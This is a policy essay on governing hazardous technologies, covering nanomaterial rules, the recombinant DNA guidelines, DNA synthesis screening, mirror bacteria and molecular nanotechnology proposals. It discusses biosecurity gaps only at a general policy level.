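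The European Commission promised to review its definition of nanomaterials by December 2014 and started in 2013. Measurement was one difficulty, because in 2012 the Commission was still planning to develop and validate methods for detecting nanomaterials. Its research service studied ways to clarify the definition's wording (JRC, 2015). The Commission did not publish a plan for revising the definition until late 2017, according to National Law Review's *The European Commission Requests Input on Revision of Recommendation* (2017). Food Packaging Forum (2019) relayed a report that the revision would have to wait until a new Commission took office.

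The European Commission (2022) adopted the new definition on 10 June 2022, seven and a half years after the review was due. The definition kept the 50 per cent threshold and limited the term to solid particles, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*.

The binding changes to REACH came before the new definition of nanomaterials. The Commission had concluded in 2012 that the law needed more specific requirements for nanomaterials. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) introduced them; it was adopted in December 2018 and applied from January 2020. The requirements rely on the 2011 definition, which was under review at the time. Waiting for the new definition would have delayed them by at least two more years, but revising a recommended definition does not by itself change a law that has copied the old wording.

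### Recombinant DNA

Scientists and the American government acted much faster on recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. By 1973 other researchers had found a fairly simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

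In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to this voluntary moratorium.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but they wanted scientists to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, chiefly the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants concentrated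 on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda.

NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned some experiments, including deliberate release of the altered organisms into the environment. NIH required laboratories that took its money to follow them, and other federal agencies applied them to their own research. Private companies did not have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered companies, but none became law.

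Cambridge, Massachusetts, took only seven months to pass a binding law on recombinant DNA research, partly because the city council could borrow containment rules that NIH had already written. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA work, and in July 1976 the council halted such experiments while a board of residents reviewed them. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

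The original guidelines proved stricter than necessary. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for the experiment. Specialists who met in 1977 had already concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers later put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself, if they were infectious at all.

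NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in January 1979 and again several times in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. In 1982 its advisory committee considered making the guidelines purely voluntary but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Why NIH could act quickly

NIH had to reach only a small number of laboratories, whose leading scientists knew one another and had asked for guidance. It also funded much of their work, so it could attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress and withdraw money from those who broke them. In 1980, Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost several grants. Because the sanction came after the experiment,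 it could only deter others.

The government had the same leverage over nanotechnology researchers, but not over manufacturers. Federal spending on nanotechnology research was about $1.7 billion in 2010, according to Bosso, and funding agencies could have attached safety conditions to that money.

Strict initial rules also gave scientists a reason to produce evidence, because evidence of safety would free them from expensive precautions. The American reporting rule gives nanomaterial firms no such incentive, but pre-market review does, as the carbon nanotube makers showed when they offered to pay for shared tests. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence arrives suits hazards that researchers can study safely in small experiments. If the only informative test might cause the catastrophe, the restrictions would have to stay.

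### Keeping a law up to date

An expiry date prompts legislators to review a law, but the law lapses if they do nothing. In 2006 Congress authorised security rules for high-risk chemical plants, to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous substances. The authority was due to end after three years, but Congress extended it repeatedly. It lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not act in time, although the House of Representatives had just voted almost unanimously to renew it. Inspectors could no longer enforce the rules at more than 3,000 sites. A law with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each renewal has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five (0.9⁵). Expiry dates are risky for protections against rare disasters because legislators may see no urgent need to renew those protections.

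The nanomaterial reporting rule has a milder form of expiry. The White House approves the EPA's questions for at most three years at a time, so the agency has to justify them again at each renewal. These renewals led the EPA to lower the number of reports it expects, but not to change the rule.

Scheduled reviews keep rules from lapsing by accident, but officials can ignore the schedule. The European Commission faced no penalty for finishing its review seven and a half years late, and neither did the White House for missing its 90-day limit. A deadline is more effective if something happens automatically when it passes. Before 2016, a firm that had notified the EPA of a new chemical could start production if the agency did not act within its review period. Since then, the firm has had to wait for a decision, so the public is not exposed to the chemical while a review is late.

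A legislature can also write the main duties into a statute and leave the technical details to an agency or a standards body. The Commission used this method for nanomaterials when it amended the annexes to REACH with the approval of a committee of member states, without reopening the law. Even so, the Commission took about six years to get from its 2012 conclusion to the new requirements.

Adopting a private standard can be much faster than writing a new rule, at least the first time. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted about 400 limits on chemicals in workplace air, most of them from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. Congress had allowed OSHA to skip the usual rule-making for two years. The association has kept revising its list, but OSHA has to go through full rule-making to change a legal limit. In 1989 OSHA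 tried to update or add 376 limits at once, and in 1992 a federal court struck them all down because OSHA had not justified each one separately. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force.

A law could instead require firms to follow the latest edition of a standard. The law would then stay current without further legislation, but whoever writes the standard could change what the law requires, and an industry association might use that power to weaken it. The risk is smaller when a public body writes the standard and must publish proposed changes for comment, as NIH does with its guidelines.

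## Whether a code that most follow is enough when one actor can do the harm

The NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA were easy to revise, but they never bound most private companies. Such a gap is often tolerable for ordinary hazards. If nine in ten factories stop dumping a solvent in a river, the river will carry roughly a tenth as much of it, and the fish may recover. The gap is more serious when one careless laboratory, or one customer who wants to kill people, could cause a catastrophe alone.

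### The last ten laboratories

Suppose 100 laboratories work with a dangerous organism. A laboratory that follows a voluntary safety code has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in any year, and one that does not has a 1 per cent chance. If 90 follow the code, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − (0.999⁹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰), or about 17 per cent. The table gives the results for other levels of coverage.

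| Laboratories that follow the code | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost certain |
| 90 | 17% | 85% |
| All 100 | 9.5% | 63% |

A code that 90 of the 100 laboratories follow is well worth having, because it achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. But persuading the last ten to join would cut the remaining risk nearly in half, from 17.3 to 9.5 per cent a year.

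Making the code stricter for its 90 members would be a poor substitute for getting the other ten to follow it. Even if the members never had an accident, there would be a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one of the other ten would. That is about the same as the total risk if all 100 followed the original code.

If the accidents were small, the gap would matter much less. Bringing in the last ten laboratories would prevent about one accident every eleven years. After an accident, victims could claim compensation, investigators could publish the causes, and the government could impose a rule on the laboratories that had stayed out. These measures would come too late to help after a catastrophe.

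The example assumes that the outsiders are ten times as dangerous as the members. If they stayed out because they had little to fix, and their yearly risk was only 0.2 per cent each, the total risk with 90 members would be 10.4 per cent, and whether the last ten joined would hardly matter. A regulator usually knows least about the firms that have not joined, so it may not be able to tell which case it faces.

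Deliberate misuse is a different problem because a malicious buyer can seek out lax suppliers. If 90 of 100 suppliers check their customers, a buyer who knows which ten do not will go to one of them, and the code will barely hinder that buyer. A buyer who does not know which suppliers check has a 10 per cent chance of success with the first order. If nothing happens after a refusal, the buyer can keep trying, and ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If a refusal brings a visit from the police, the buyer may be stopped after the first attempt. A code with incomplete coverage can therefore still stop some attackers, as long as suppliers report suspicious orders and outsiders cannot easily find out which suppliers are lax.

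### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA online by sending the sequence they want to a supplier, who makes it chemically and posts it to them. Screening is meant to keep suppliers from selling the genetic material of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Software compares the order with known dangerous sequences, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If there is a match, a specialist may examine the order and ask about its purpose. The supplier can then fill, refuse or report the order.

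Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders without being legally required to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to a few firms in the early 2000s, including Blue Heron Biotech. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Blue Heron tested software that compared orders with a list of the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. The firm could run it without sending customers' confidential sequences to an outside database.

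The firms were also worried about clumsy laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a penalty of 25 years to life. The definition covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers feared that they could help commit a serious crime just by filling an order. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium to harmonise their security practices and lobby for clearer regulation. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

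Pressure to cut costs nearly weakened the next attempt at a code. In 2009 a group founded by German suppliers was finishing a code that required human experts to assess each possible match between an order and a dangerous sequence. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a rival standard that would check orders automatically against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep up to date. It would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough. After criticism, its proponents withdrew it within months. That November, both companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had a common protocol for screening sequences and customers.

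IGSC has high coverage for a voluntary scheme. It estimated in 2017 that screening reached about 80 per cent of the global commercial market, according to Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Its members include two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, although China has no national guidance on screening. But the estimate measures share of sales rather than share of suppliers, and a malicious buyer needs only one supplier willing to fill the order. Published tests, including one by the Guardian in 2006, have shown that some suppliers fill orders that careful screening would have stopped.

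Firms that skip screening save money, so the market favours them over firms that pay for it, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes. This is free riding, but firms outside the code may also attract the customers it was meant to stop.

### From guidance to a funding condition

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening and said federal funding should depend on buying from compliant suppliers. But it warned that scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. An interagency group that began work in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update as the science changed and which would not require a new regulatory system.

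The US health department (HHS) published draft screening guidance eight days after the International Gene Synthesis Consortium announced its formation. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary, as was the broader guidance HHS issued in 2023. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written soon afterwards, found that no country legally required suppliers to screen orders.

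In April 2024, more than 17 years after the advisers' recommendation, the White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which recipients of federal life science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. The condition was due to start on 26 April 2025 for sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and to extend to sequences of 50 or more in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

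The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is considerably stricter. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier that wants federally funded customers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

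An institution that breaks the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Under the 2024 framework, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now test screeners and suppliers itself, if it has the money. Drawing on the journal *Science*, 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move to verification but doubted that the funding would arrive.

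### Why a condition on buyers is not enough

The policy restricts buyers who take federal money, and a terrorist is unlikely to be one of them. It can stop a malicious buyer only indirectly, if suppliers that set up screening for their federal customers also screen everyone else. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Science he hoped they would. NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

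Under a voluntary code, information that helps honest buyers can also help dishonest ones. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will maintain a public list of approved suppliers because universities need to know where they may buy. But a supplier's absence from the list might help someone looking for a lax one, although some unlisted suppliers will screen their orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes among the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 that a malicious buyer should not be able to identify lax suppliers easily. The list would reveal much less if the law required every supplier to screen.

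Sentinel Bio also wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those passed the test, 28 per cent of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. Meeting these goals would be a large improvement, but it would deter a determined buyer only if combined with the uncertainty and the reporting.

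Two bills before Congress would go further than the funding condition. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill followed in August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

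Unusually, much of the industry supports a legal requirement to screen. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for one, alongside Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense because a firm that already screens would pay little more under the law, while its cheaper rivals would lose their advantage.

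There is reason to look carefully at the rules large suppliers ask for. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that established companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. They suggest that public standards and a competitive market in screening services would let a small supplier buy screening instead of building its own system.

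Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect a mandate to cost little. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on an assumed probability of attack, which nobody can measure well. But the low cost is easier to establish than the benefit, and a cheap precaution can be worthwhile without reducing the risk by much.

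### Where the law stands

The table shows how far the main schemes had progressed by late 2026. By then, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a national law requiring all suppliers to screen, and the European Union had only proposed one.

| Scheme | Who must comply | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Nobody by law; members agree to follow it | No legal penalty | In use since 2009 |
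| American national policy | Recipients of federal life science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Every supplier that sells to American customers | Legal enforcement | Before Congress |
| British guidance | Nobody; suppliers and users may follow it | None | Published October 2024 |
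| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

A law in one large market could influence suppliers elsewhere. American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that an American law could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers, but the risk from the other half would remain. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

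Even complete coverage would not prevent every biological attack. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objects that the new American policy ignores both other ways of making dangerous pathogens and the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too. According to Epstein and colleagues, biosecurity professionals stress that ordering DNA is only the first step in a complicated process. A malicious buyer also needs skill, equipment and time, so the chance of a successful attack is much lower than the chance of buying dangerous DNA.

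These are good reasons not to rely on screening alone, but they don't weaken the case for covering every supplier, because lax suppliers remain the easiest for an attacker to use.

### Mirror bacteria

A malicious buyer still has to turn DNA into a weapon, but a well-meaning scientist could one day cause a catastrophe with a single successful experiment, by creating a mirror bacterium. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, as a left hand is of a right. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect the bacterium, and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

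In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria to people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international research community then took up the issue. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

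Nobody has made a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning, but this is little evidence of whether voluntary restraint works, because nobody can make one yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar meeting was a much better test, because scientists could already do the work and chose to wait.

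*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who fear mirror life want more than restraint and have been pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. The American government has gone part of the way by barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). That policy resulted from President Trump's order of May 2025, which told officials to restrict dangerous biological research and also called for a new DNA screening framework.

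That policy leaves a gap much like the one in DNA screening. An institution that takes federal money must report dangerous research it carries out with other funds. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although not doing so may affect its chances of federal funding later. Closing the gap would take a statute, and as of September 2026 no country was known to have banned mirror life by law.

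### Whether restraint could be enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving mirror life to voluntary restraint for now. Very few laboratories are likely to have the skills to make a mirror bacterium in the early years, and their scientists will probably know one another. Most will depend on public funding and on the good opinion of colleagues who consider the work reckless. No company sells a product that needs a mirror bacterium, so a laboratory that holds back won't lose customers to one that goes ahead. Laboratories don't face the commercial pressure that undermines DNA screening.

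The case for relying on a voluntary code weakens as more laboratories become able to do the harm. Suppose each capable laboratory has a 1 per cent chance in any year of deciding to go ahead despite the code. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent a year with five laboratories and nearly 40 per cent with 50, even if the scientists are just as responsible on average. Peer pressure would also be harder to apply in the larger group, because a smaller share of the scientists would know one another.

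A profit motive could also appear. Ireland reports that mirror-image molecules might help scientists discover new and more effective medicines. Researchers can make and study these molecules without creating a living mirror organism, but if one of the molecules became a valuable drug, a company might want a mirror microbe to produce it in quantity. Even without a market, scientists might want to make the first mirror cell because whoever did so would become famous.

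A government that waits for these pressures may run out of time. The American reporting rule for nanomaterials took thirteen years. If work on a mirror-life rule began in late 2026 and took as long, it would finish near the end of 2039, three years after the earliest date in RAND's range. Legislators could pass a short ban much faster, but they could also spend years arguing about its wording.

The July 2026 policy shows why the wording matters. It covers seven broad kinds of research that make biological agents more dangerous, and the American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose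 or too strict. 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

A ban on mirror bacteria could be much narrower, forbidding the creation of any mirror organism that can reproduce but allowing research on individual mirror molecules. Legislators would still have to decide how close to a living mirror cell scientists may get, because some of the cell's components would also be useful in medicine. But the ban would not close a working laboratory programme or take a product off the market. Mirror life is an unusual exception to the Collingridge dilemma because scientists have described the danger while the technology is still easy to stop.

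The main weakness of a national ban is that it would apply only within one country. If ten countries had capable laboratories and nine banned the work, a laboratory in the tenth could still create an organism that spread to all of them. The Biological Weapons Convention binds most countries, but it does not forbid peaceful research. A national ban would still reduce the number of laboratories that could lawfully do the work, and it would bind privately funded ones that the American policy can only encourage to comply.

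## Proposals to control molecular nanotechnology by guideline, law or treaty

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria years before anyone could make one, and the American engineer K. Eric Drexler did the same for molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", programmable machines the size of bacteria that would build products molecule by molecule and could also build more assemblers. According to *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), Drexler at first kept quiet about the idea because he feared where it might lead, but then decided that someone else was bound to think of it. He later found that the physicist Richard Feynman already had, decades earlier.

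### Grey goo and its limits

Drexler feared that artificial plants might crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything might spread on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days. People came to call this scenario grey goo. Because one laboratory accident could start it, Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

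*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to calculate how fast self-replicating machines could consume the world's living matter. Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated that the smallest machine able to live off plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The world's living matter weighs about 5 trillion tonnes and contains enough carbon for more than a trillion tonnes of machines. A single machine would multiply to that mass in 109 doublings, or about three hours.

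The machines would also have to reach the material they consume, and they would give off heat as they worked. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. Machines that worked too fast would overheat the material they consume, and satellites would detect the warming well before that. The table shows how long the process would take if each limit applied alone.

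| Limit | Assumption | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One machine at the start, a new copy every 100 seconds | 3 hours |
| Spread on the wind | Release at one site | 30 days |
| Spread on the wind | Release at a million sites | 40 minutes |
| Waste heat, with 4°C of warming | 100 megajoules per kilogram | 20 months |
| Waste heat, with 4°C of warming | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram | 14 hours for the last doubling |

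Freitas relies on having 20 months, which he considers plenty of time to mount a defence. That figure depends almost entirely on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought that a very refined process might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the time to hours. Freitas replies that nobody has a design for such a process, and that a machine able to digest every kind of plant and animal would probably be inefficient. His reply is plausible for the first such machines but gives little reason to think later ones would be inefficient too.

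Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves less time to respond. Airborne machines that used sunlight and carbon dioxide could darken the whole sky in about two days, ignoring the time they would need to spread. Instruments would detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight only three and a half hours before the sky was fully dark. Even monitors that could detect a hundred-millionth of the final quantity of machines would give only about 14 hours' warning. Freitas proposes defensive robots that would drag fine nets through the air, but one sweep would take 24 hours. The robots would also have to be ready at a million sites beforehand, so early detection would help only if the defences had already been built.

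Freitas thought that grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that could live off nature would take a long, deliberate effort. But an attacker could make that effort, and the machines might multiply unnoticed, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. To catch them while they were still multiplying, Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic inspectors that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts of power, but no government has ever run a system nearly as intrusive.

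He made three more immediate recommendations. The first was that governments agree an international moratorium on building artificial life out of non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves. The moratorium would have exempted computer simulations and most other work on molecular nanotechnology. He also recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots and that researchers start a long-term programme on countermeasures.

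### Factories instead of free-living machines

Drexler himself later played down grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing does not need machines that can copy themselves in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler said that systems without self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from research and strategic competition.

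Their alternative resembles an ordinary factory. Molecular machines would sit in fixed positions, draw power from a common supply and pass parts along conveyors. They would join small parts into larger ones until the product was finished. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since it would have no fuel, instructions or way to find food.

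The factory as a whole could still make another factory. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) cites Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. With enough material and power, its owners could turn one factory into a million in 20 hours, then switch from making factories to making weapons.

Military use worries some of the technology's supporters more than grey goo does. Phoenix and Treder call grey goo "a feeble weapon compared to what could be designed", and list surveillance networks, aerospace weapons and microscopic devices that attack people. Jacobstein expects cheap precision munitions. Reynolds quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who said in 1995 that the military uses had even greater potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. If a lead of a few days could decide a war, each side would have reason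 to strike first or to cheat on an agreement.

### Whether such machines are possible

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes. In 2001 he argued that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide all the atoms around the reaction site, and there was no room for that many manipulators (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the manipulators (the "sticky fingers" problem).

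Drexler and his colleagues replied that they had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. Living cells contain machines, such as enzymes and ribosomes, that assemble molecules precisely by bringing reactive parts together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things. Cells are good evidence that molecular machines can exist, but much weaker evidence that a dry factory could make diamond parts.

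In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the feasibility of molecular nanotechnology for Congress. It found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might eventually reach, and recommended experiments. Treder (2008) wrote in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* that the debate about feasibility seemed largely over. However, nobody had settled it by building a working factory, and Treder ran an organisation that campaigned on the subject.

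It is still unsettled whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. Chemists have built molecular motors and pumps, and physicists can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, as IBM's researchers did when they spelled out the company's name in xenon. Neither technique can build a large, complicated object. Jacobstein thought in 2006 that molecular manufacturing systems might take more than a decade to develop, and twenty years later they still do not exist. The slow progress suggests that the problem is harder than enthusiasts expected, but nobody has shown that solving it is impossible.

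### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the most famous case for stopping some research. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might one day let small groups cause similar destruction with knowledge alone, and that anything that copied itself could spread far beyond where it was released. He proposed that scientists relinquish the most dangerous research, even if it might have saved some lives.

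The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the ETC Group wanted to halt all nanotechnology research, on sunscreens as well as assemblers, until scientists had resolved the safety issues.

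The usual objection to a ban is that it would have to be perfect, and that an imperfect one would make the world more dangerous. The Foresight Institute argues that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) adds that a ban would mainly slow down responsible groups, who would otherwise develop defences.

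This reply assumes that a secret project is about as likely to succeed as an open one. Suppose that without a ban 100 groups would work on self-copying machines, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of releasing a dangerous one. The chance of at least one release would be 87 per cent a year. If a ban left only one group, working in secret with the same chance of a release, the risk would fall to 2 per cent a year. An imperfect ban could therefore do a lot of good, unless it also stopped the other 99 groups from building a defence that would have worked.

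The dispute is therefore largely about defence. Freitas thought a shield against self-copying machines was feasible, though expensive, while Joy considered a worldwide shield too dangerous to deploy. Nobody can test either view without the technology. Giving up the research would lose the world little protection if Joy was right, but it might lose the only protection available if Freitas was.

### The Foresight guidelines

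The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, preferred to make the machines safe by design. Twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds, met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and began to draft voluntary guidelines. The main design rules for a self-copying machine are:

- It must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- It should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
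- It should need instructions broadcast from outside, so that it stops when the signal stops.
- It should carry its own blueprint only in encrypted form, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into nonsense.
- It should have a built-in end date and leave a record of its copying.

Encrypting a machine's blueprint is meant to prevent evolution. A bacterium that makes a small error in copying its DNA usually produces a slightly different bacterium, and occasionally a more successful one. A machine with an error in its encrypted blueprint would not work at all.

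Several safeguards together could make an accident extremely unlikely. If three safeguards each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, all three would fail together once in a billion. But a designer who wanted a dangerous machine would leave all three out. Jacobstein accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

The guidelines rely on incentives to attract firms. Insurers might offer discounts to developers that certified their compliance, and companies would have to accept self-regulation before gaining access to more advanced technology. Joy, who joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute also wanted governments and companies that refused to follow the rules to lose access to patents, technology and markets. That penalty could work only if the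 people who controlled the technology agreed to withhold it.

By the sixth version, in 2006, the guidelines included scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admitted that industry was slow to accept the guidelines because they openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation. He described soft law as only a first line of defence and hoped that the guidelines would become specific enough to support enforceable law, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties.

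The guidelines are much better suited to preventing the accident that worried Drexler in 1986 than the deliberate misuse that worried him later. The claim that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would fail applies to them too, because a group willing to ignore a ban would certainly ignore a guideline. Their advantage over a ban is that they let everyone else keep working and perhaps prepare a defence.

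### Reynolds's three futures

In a November 2002 report, Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared prohibition, military control and light regulation, and favoured light regulation. He published a revised version the next year. UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) notes that he sat on the Foresight Institute's board, and he had helped to draft the institute's guidelines.

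Reynolds has several objections to prohibition besides the need for perfection. Legislators would struggle to define what to ban. A ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research that leads to them, while a wider ban would cover computer chips and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, because researchers mostly used computers and microscopes, some of them homemade, and needed no uranium plant or unusual chemicals. Officials would also have to approve any research close to what was banned, which would slow honest scientists without stopping those who worked in secret.

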